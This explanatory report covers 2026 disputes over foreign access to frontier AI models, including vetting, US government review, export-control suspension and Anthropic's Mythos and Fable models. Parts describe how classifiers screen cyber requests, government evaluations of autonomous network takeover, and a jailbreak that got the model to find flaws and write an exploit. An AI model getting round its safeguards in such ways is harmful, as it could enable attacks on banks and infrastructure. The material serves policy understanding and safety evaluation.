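# Foreign access to frontier AI models: vetting, government sponsorship, suspension and liability

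## What is foreign access to a frontier model, and why is it contested?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Foreign access is the use of such a model by people or institutions outside the developer's home country. Most of the world has no other kind of access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) count only two producer states in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China, which together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The companies used to decide largely for themselves who could use their models and on what terms. In 2026 governments began to treat these decisions as a matter of national security, mainly because the models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

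A large bank in Toronto, for example, would want to find the security flaws in its payment systems before attackers do. These systems run on millions of lines of code, some of it decades old, and a frontier model can read the code and find many of the flaws. The bank would most like to use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the regulator sent bank technology chiefs a warning about this model in April 2026. According to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the concern was that advanced models could leave banks less time to find and fix their flaws.

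Defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate because most of the work is the same. To find a flaw, a model reads the code, guesses at an input the programmers did not foresee, and tries it. A defender then writes a patch, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. Up to that point their requests can be identical, and the text of a request does not reveal whether the person asking owns the code. People in the field call such an ability "dual use".

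The timing of access also matters. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, since its models now find them faster than people can deal with them. A bank that gets the model on the same day as its attackers is therefore already behind, because patching flaws takes longer than finding them.

### The Mythos and Fable models

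Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It first gave access to roughly 50 organisations through a defensive programme named Project Glasswing. On 2 June, it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems, known as classifiers, monitored its traffic. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. The Glasswing partners received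 Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For the Toronto bank, Fable 5 would do nearly all the office work at full strength, but the weaker Opus 4.8 would handle the search for security flaws.

A US order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide for a time. The current versions, as of December 2026, are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. Fable is still available to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass a check, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their main American rivals are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models and Google's Gemini 4.

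The best outside measure of the first Mythos model's hacking ability is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute gave the model "capture-the-flag" problems, in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level problems, which no model could complete before April 2025.

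The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

That network was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once inside the network, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the attacks seen so far relied on familiar lapses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A foreign bank without Mythos can therefore still do something to protect itself, and much of the work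 is routine and well understood.

Some scepticism about the companies' own announcements is fair. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that some observers saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that firms that need vast investment have reasons to advertise how dangerous their products are. The institute's results are more credible here because it does not sell the model.

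Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, while its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. The company's general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. On this test, at least, a model outside the Mythos class outperformed the previous Mythos. Safeguards kept that ability from ordinary users, so it matters a great deal who gets a version without them.

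### Forms of access

"Access" can mean anything from typing into a web page to owning a copy of the model, and the provider (the company that develops and serves the model) keeps less control the closer access comes to ownership.

With the public app, the model runs on computers the provider controls, and the user receives only text and files. The provider can see the account, the requests and the answers. It can refuse a single request, close an account, block a country or turn the model off for everyone. Anthropic requires records of traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, to be kept for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It has promised not to train new models on those records.

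A programming interface, or API, lets the bank's own software send the requests automatically, perhaps thousands an hour. The provider can still inspect the traffic and cancel the customer's key. It knows which customer is paying but often not which person is behind a request, because the customer may be passing on requests from employees, contractors or its own clients, and a cloud company may be reselling the access. For this reason the 30-day rule applies on other companies' platforms as well as Anthropic's.

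Approved defenders can get Mythos, a version with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The technical connection is usually the same as before, so the provider can still cut it off, but the filter that would have stopped a dangerous request is weaker or gone. Most of the protection now comes from choosing the right customers. By default, Mythos users must accept the 30-day records. However, some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores none of their data, and eligible members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program who already have such an agreement may keep it for Mythos 5.2. As a result, the provider holds the fewest records on some of the users with the fewest filters. The exception is a stopgap until Anthropic can offer automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems.

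Testing before release gives outsiders access to a model the public has not seen, sometimes without its filters. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers compared several models already in use, and ran the American ones with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure the most the models could do. As long as a model under test stays on the provider's machines, the provider can watch the test and end it, but cannot take back what the testers have learned.

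How freely a developer can refuse a test depends on the law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access under the AI Act. RUSI objects more to the American scheme's use of a classified threshold to select models, which prevents outsiders from checking the criteria, than to the government seeing the models first.

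Hosting a copy in the user's own country is a bigger step, and its effect depends on who runs the machines. If the provider's staff run them, the provider sees and controls about as much as before, but local courts and police can now reach the equipment. If a local operator runs them, the provider sees only what the operator must report under the contract and what the software sends back. To switch the model off, the provider may have to withhold a licence key or ask the operator to shut it down. Woodward and Rogoyski consider control over where and how a model runs a form of independence that smaller states can realistically achieve, unlike training their own frontier model. That independence is limited, though, because an order to an American provider about its foreign users binds the provider wherever the computers are.

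The last kind of access is to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the provider, who then can't see how it is used or switch it off. The holder can also remove the safeguards. When the weights are published, anyone can do this, as with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

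### Who is involved

In the Toronto case, Anthropic is the provider and the bank is the institution. The United States is the home government because Anthropic is based there, and Canada is the host government. There is also the individual user, such as a security engineer at the bank, who may be careless or dishonest even if the bank is neither.

The parties that control the bank's access to the model may know little about the bank. Canada's regulator supervises the bank and knows it well but can't control its access. Anthropic can, but it may know little about a foreign customer beyond what is in an application form and a traffic log. Washington can give Anthropic orders even if it has never heard of the bank.

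Vetting, sponsorship and suspension connect these parties, and public debate often conflates them. Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, ownership, purpose and security before granting access. Anthropic does this for Mythos, and each new Glasswing partner had to meet its security requirements. Sponsorship would go further, with a government, most naturally the host government, vouching for the bank and accepting stated duties for how the bank behaves. The term describes an arrangement here, not an existing programme. Suspension means withdrawing access, temporarily or indefinitely, from one user, a class of users or everyone. The provider carries it out, but the home government may make the decision.

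Access is contested because each party has something to lose. A provider that admits the wrong customer may give a criminal the means to carry out attacks. If it admits too few customers, software flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic says its first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need tools of this kind. Host governments worry about dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access as a privilege that the producer state can withdraw in days, even from an ally. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse is available to those who are excluded, which a bank refused Mythos in 2026 would have had trouble finding out.

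### Three meanings of "foreign"

Rules about foreign access draw the line in different places, and people who argue about them often have different lines in mind.

The simplest test of foreign access is the user's location. Anthropic's terms of service have long barred use in certain regions, including mainland China. Companies got round this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), so in September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test. Dawn reported that it now refuses any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions, wherever the organisation operates.

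The US order of June 2026 defined foreign access by nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. US export law has long worked in a similar way and can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". It uses the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents and includes any organisation not established under US law. A company's status therefore depends on where it is registered, which may not be where its owners are.

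Tests of foreign access based on ownership, location and nationality can give different results. In June 2026 JPMorgan Chase, an American-owned bank, removed Claude from the list of approved models for its Hong Kong staff. The Next Web's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* noted that colleagues elsewhere could still use it. The restriction depended on location, so a US citizen working in the Hong Kong office lost access too. A Canadian on a work visa in the New York office kept Claude, but the order of 12 June, which applied by nationality, barred that same person from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

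Accounts of the bank's motive differ. Semafor reported pressure from both the US government and Anthropic, while The Standard's *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff FT reports* attributed the decision to the wording of Anthropic's usage terms in its agreement with the bank. The contract looks like the better explanation, since Goldman Sachs had made a similar decision in April, two months before the order.

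## Who decides which foreign institutions get access?

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos. By July, the White House was approving the users, according to press reports. Congress passed no law in between. Officials mostly got what they wanted by asking, so it is often hard to tell who made a particular decision.

### Project Glasswing and the White House's objection

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are American, and JPMorgan Chase is the only bank among them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants.

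Providers usually sell a new model to anyone who will pay, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, explaining that "we are not confident that everybody should have access right now". The Next Web, in *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, found it very unusual for a private company to decide alone where such a list ends. Anthropic had, however, briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, before the launch. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, also had the model.

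Other parts of the US government were still seeking access to Mythos when the government began to take an interest in who else got it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the two sides were in court. In mid-April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and Anthropic on terms of access for federal agencies.

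At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed official, that the White House did not want Anthropic to raise the number of organisations with Mythos from roughly 50 to 120. Officials had told the company so directly, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They said that more users would increase the risk of misuse, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the model down for the federal government, including the NSA.

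A foreign bank can address concerns about misuse by passing stricter checks, but it can't fix a shortage of computing power. If users have to wait for the model, the official's argument implies that the US government should get access first.

The worry about misuse had some basis, since a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day it launched. The claim about computing power is harder to judge. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks on admitting more parties were under way. But the company was not a neutral source, because it was then raising money partly to pay for more computing power.

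On 2 June, about five weeks after the White House objected, Anthropic admitted some 150 more organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed admitting. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand but did not explain what had changed officials' minds.

The company chose the new partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A software vendor with customers in many countries can meet that test, but a bank in a small country would struggle to, however important it is at home.

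### How foreign applicants fared

| Applicant | April and May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview | Did not get Mythos 5.1 in September; the US reportedly dropped its objection to early testing in October |
| Japan's government and large banks | Finance minister discussed access with the US Treasury Secretary | Government and some financial institutions got access on 2 June |
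| German banks, backed by the Bundesbank | No access | Germany reportedly among the countries in the June expansion |
| European Commission | No Mythos; OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber | Still seeking Mythos in early July, but had GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Singapore's government | No direct access | Not on the reported list of countries in the June expansion |

The list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which cited one person familiar with the matter. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays the list, the new partners included organisations in eight European countries, including Germany and France, and in Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That makes fourteen countries, but Anthropic spoke of more than fifteen, so a country missing from the list may still have partners. Canada is on the list,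 but the Toronto bank would still need to be one of the organisations chosen.

The best-documented case is Japan's, which the Japanese and US finance ministries handled. Satsuki Katayama, the Japanese finance minister, had dinner with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 May and met him again the next morning. She told him that allies should respond together to cyber threats from AI, and he agreed, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that she later said Bessent had told her of plans to give Mythos to the Japanese government and Japanese companies within two weeks.

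The Nikkei newspaper reported that Bessent had probably also informed Japan's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, according to The Star's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) gives the same timetable, citing a person with direct knowledge. All three banks declined to comment.

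Katayama announced the result late on 2 June, having coordinated the timing with the American side. According to the transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, she said Japan's government and some financial institutions were included because of an agreement with the US Treasury. When reporters pressed her for the banks' names, she refused, saying the contracts were between private parties. She added that Anthropic was a private company "at least in principle", even if the government was "taking a leading role". She said Japan's government had paid nothing and had no part in the contracts.

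This account comes from Katayama, who had every reason to credit her own diplomacy, and Anthropic's announcement lists the US government as only one of several groups the company had worked with. But Katayama had publicly named a date, and access arrived roughly when Bessent had promised it, so the Treasury seems to have done more than pass on a message.

In the Japanese arrangement, giving a bank access also means giving access to people outside the bank. Katayama pointed out that ordinary companies do not write all their own code and would rely on specialists from their IT vendors for the practical work. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government would not disclose whether companies outside finance had access, although Japan counts fifteen sectors, including electricity and water, as critical infrastructure.

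German officials had seen earlier that they might have to go through Washington. On 21 April the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, argued that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Eight days later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Becker of Reuters in an interview that he wanted the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States". He said German banks knew about the threat but could not test what Mythos would find in their systems without having it. He also worried that companies could come to depend on state assistance to get such tools.

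European regulators did at least get information. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that by mid-May Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, where the authorities of large economies coordinate financial regulation. Supervisors can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but not what flaws a particular bank has.

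OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's limits on access. In April it had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted users through Trusted Access for Cyber, when Anthropic had admitted about fifty. GPT-5.4-Cyber was weaker than Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws. In May OpenAI offered European partners its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said in Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* that such capabilities should go to Europe's many defenders, "not just the few". A Commission spokesperson said talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Competition helped the Commission, because one provider's refusal made it a more attractive customer for another.

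Washington was still involved. According to Japan's Financial Services Agency, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Katayama during a visit on 29 May that the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber "in coordination with the U.S. government".

The Commission was still waiting for access to Mythos at the beginning of July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to check its dangers, but this power does not give a European bank a tool for finding flaws in its own code.

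Singapore's government was the most resigned to its lack of access. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos. He advised members not to assume that Singapore would always get early access to every frontier model, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. Singapore's financial regulator had called in the heads of the major banks to discuss the risk, and India's finance minister held a similar meeting on 23 April. Six weeks later, India appeared on the Financial Times list but Singapore did not, and nobody has publicly explained why.

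### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its expansion. Section 3 covers the release of new models and applies to any "covered frontier model", a label that depends on the model's ability in cyber operations. The order sets no threshold for that ability. Government agencies were to develop a classified test, and the NSA director decides which models pass it after consulting other officials.

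A developer can take three voluntary steps under the order. It can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before any public release. If Anthropic planned to give partners a new model on 31 March, US agencies could have it from 1 March. The Toronto bank would get it on 31 March if Anthropic and the government had selected the bank together. Otherwise the bank would have to wait for a wider release, which may never happen for a model like Mythos.

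The order does not specify whether foreign partners can get early access. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order does not specify whose infrastructure. Elsewhere, it gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators, and its opening section refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort". The order was evidently written with American institutions in mind, but nothing in the text prevents an official from including a Japanese bank.

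A separate clause provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model with advanced cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them. Section 5 also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users, so it did not need section 3.

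Wilson Sonsini also raises practical problems. The government will share its test results with developers only "as appropriate", and it has no deadline for answering their questions. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision would have trouble contesting it, because the standard is secret. Excluded institutions are in an even weaker position. Section 5 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so the Toronto bank could not sue under the order if officials rejected it as a partner.

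### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The order also called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, to bring together companies and infrastructure operators. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and organise the distribution of patches. The case for such a body is obvious, since many organisations are now using similar models to examine the same widely used software. The White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle.

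Under the order, the clearinghouse does not choose who may use a model. But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in the same week that the administration had taken over this decision from the companies. One of the two expected the White House to use Gold Eagle to approve the companies that get new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* inferred that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cyber model, would need explicit government approval.

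A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. This and the account from CNBC's sources could both be true, because the official was talking about whether a company may release a model, while the sources were talking about who may use it before its general release. However, CNBC's report relies on two anonymous people, and neither company had confirmed that it needed permission for individual partners.

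In August, the government finished the framework for reviewing models and showed it to selected companies, but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from two articles. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, few employees could access them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form, because an early version might behave quite differently from the one released to users.

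The framework does not cover open-weight models. A foreign institution can download one without asking the US government for permission, so the rules most affect institutions that want a closed American model.

In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners under the White House's AI framework. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf had told Axios in July that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that countries could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". In October, Adam Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as unsettled in Lawfare. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether these governments qualify as partners and whether the framework forbids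 companies to share models with them.

American companies were confused too. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, though companies had no clear rules for obtaining it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that month that the framework was still unpublished. A coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large developers because they have read the rules and most of their smaller competitors have not.

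The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the test classified. A published list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would be useful to attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Neither reason explains why the conditions for becoming a trusted partner have to be secret. The government could publish what it requires of a bank, such as background checks on staff or a record of patching software promptly, without revealing anything about the models.

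### The dispute over British testing

Until September, the UK AI Security Institute had better access than most foreign institutions. Leading developers voluntarily let it test models before release, and it evaluated Mythos Preview when apparently no EU government or company had the model. Unlike a bank, the institute uses its access to measure what a model can do, which helps the public and other governments check the developer's claims.

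On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had apparently already complied. It had released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, not to the institute. The company said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

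A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and that it did so with every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners.

This makes some sense for a bank or a power company, which would use the model to repair its own systems and could learn of flaws in widely used software before American users had fixed them. It makes less sense for the institute, because British testers would mostly run the model on practice targets and their results could help American defenders. The delay also removed an independent check during the weeks when only the developer and one government knew what the model could do.

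On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times carried the Reuters version of the story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which is better evidence of the reversal because it includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The institute therefore seems to have had that model before its launch on 9 November.

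### Voluntary review or licensing?

The White House describes the whole process as voluntary, and the text of the order supports this, since it neither requires developers to accept the 30-day review nor penalizes them for declining. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, likewise says the scheme stops short of formal licensing. It counts this as a weakness because dangerous models could escape review if a major developer stayed out.

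Critics reply that a developer cannot really refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" with mandatory implications. Axios described an "ad-hoc licensing regime", and Conner a de facto licensing system. Their concern extends beyond the order. Axios noted in July that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on Fable and Mythos but could pull back access again when it saw fit. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June because of government concerns. Companies consider both precedents when they respond to a White House request.

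Providers still seem to draw up the lists, but the US government seems to have a veto, which officials mostly exercise by asking. In April the White House objected, and the expansion went ahead only after weeks of talks. In September it asked for a delay, and Anthropic appears to have complied. Both objections lasted only weeks, so the veto has so far delayed access more than it has blocked it. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a provider that refused, and none openly did in these episodes. American officials can also use their influence to help a foreign institution get access, as Bessent seems to have done for Japan.

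An actual licensing system would be better for foreign applicants in some respects, because licensing authorities normally publish who may apply and what they consider, and they often allow an appeal. Anthropic has accepted applications for Mythos 5.2 since November, so the Toronto bank can at least apply to the company. Unless the framework becomes public, the bank cannot know whether the US government also has a say in the decision, or how to improve its chances there.

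## What happened when the United States suspended foreign access in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US administration pressed Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which had been public for three days. When Anthropic had done neither by late afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop serving foreigners without a licence. By that night no customer, American or foreign, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The controls lasted eighteen days.

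### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

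Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two people familiar with the company told them that he brought it up on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two men spoke the same day.

Most accounts of Friday also come from unnamed people. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic said that evening that the Commerce letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. The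 90-minute deadline therefore seems to have come from the phone call, although some reports attribute it to the order, which took effect immediately.

Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division, which resells Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but reporters at Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies. According to the Reuters story, published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the stated reason was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The letter required a licence for any export of either model and for any transfer to a foreign national, and it threatened "prompt criminal and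 civil penalties". Trade lawyers call this an is-informed letter because it informs one company that a specified export now needs a licence. Lawyers still dispute whether a foreigner's use of a model on American servers is an export.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider usually knows a customer's email address and payment details and can guess a location from the internet connection, but none of these shows nationality. A French student in Boston, for example, can have an American bank card. Nationality is even harder to check for business customers, because a bank's software may send requests from employees of thirty nationalities through a single API key.

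Anthropic could probably have blocked most foreign countries that evening, because it already refused customers in places such as mainland China. But the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and only a nationality check could have separated them from other users there. An order limited to users abroad would have let some foreigners through, but most Americans would have kept access to the models.

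The company could have applied for licences, but it had no published criteria to meet. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick what criteria and timeline would apply. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access.

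The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff. Many were born abroad and need the models for their work, according to Axios, and those who were still foreign nationals could not lawfully use them without a licence. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing that had received Mythos 5 lost access to it within three days. Japan had secured its place in that programme only on 2 June, after weeks of diplomacy. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a bank could go back to Opus 4.8, but it was much worse than Mythos at finding security flaws.

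Some customers had already built their businesses on the new models. One of them, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on 23 June and said the loss of access was making its business less viable.

### What is known about the trigger

Few people have spoken on the record about what triggered the order. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that it came after the government learned of Amazon's report. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI chief, had given his account on 13 June. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

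In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre.

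Everything else comes from anonymous sources, who disagree on the main point, whether Anthropic refused to resolve the issue. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve anything.

The government's distrust may have predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the report is right, the jailbreak prompted an order that part of the government already wanted.

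### Was the response proportionate?

Anthropic describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. In its first statement, the company said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. The company concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

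Anthropic's statement of 12 June argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said narrow ones are probably unavoidable, so applying the same standard to every provider would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not object to government intervention as such. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that, two days before the order, the company had proposed giving governments legal power to block dangerous models. It wanted a transparent process set out in law, which a private letter with no technical findings did not provide.

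Outside opinions count for more here because Anthropic was defending its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, though Anthropic had given her the report. CAISI tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

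Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had produced, while Sacks was judging it by what the model could do without its safeguards. His worry is reasonable, since one harmless result is little evidence of what a more determined user might get. But officials have not published any test in which the technique got more than routine work out of Fable 5, so the public evidence falls far short of justifying a worldwide shutdown.

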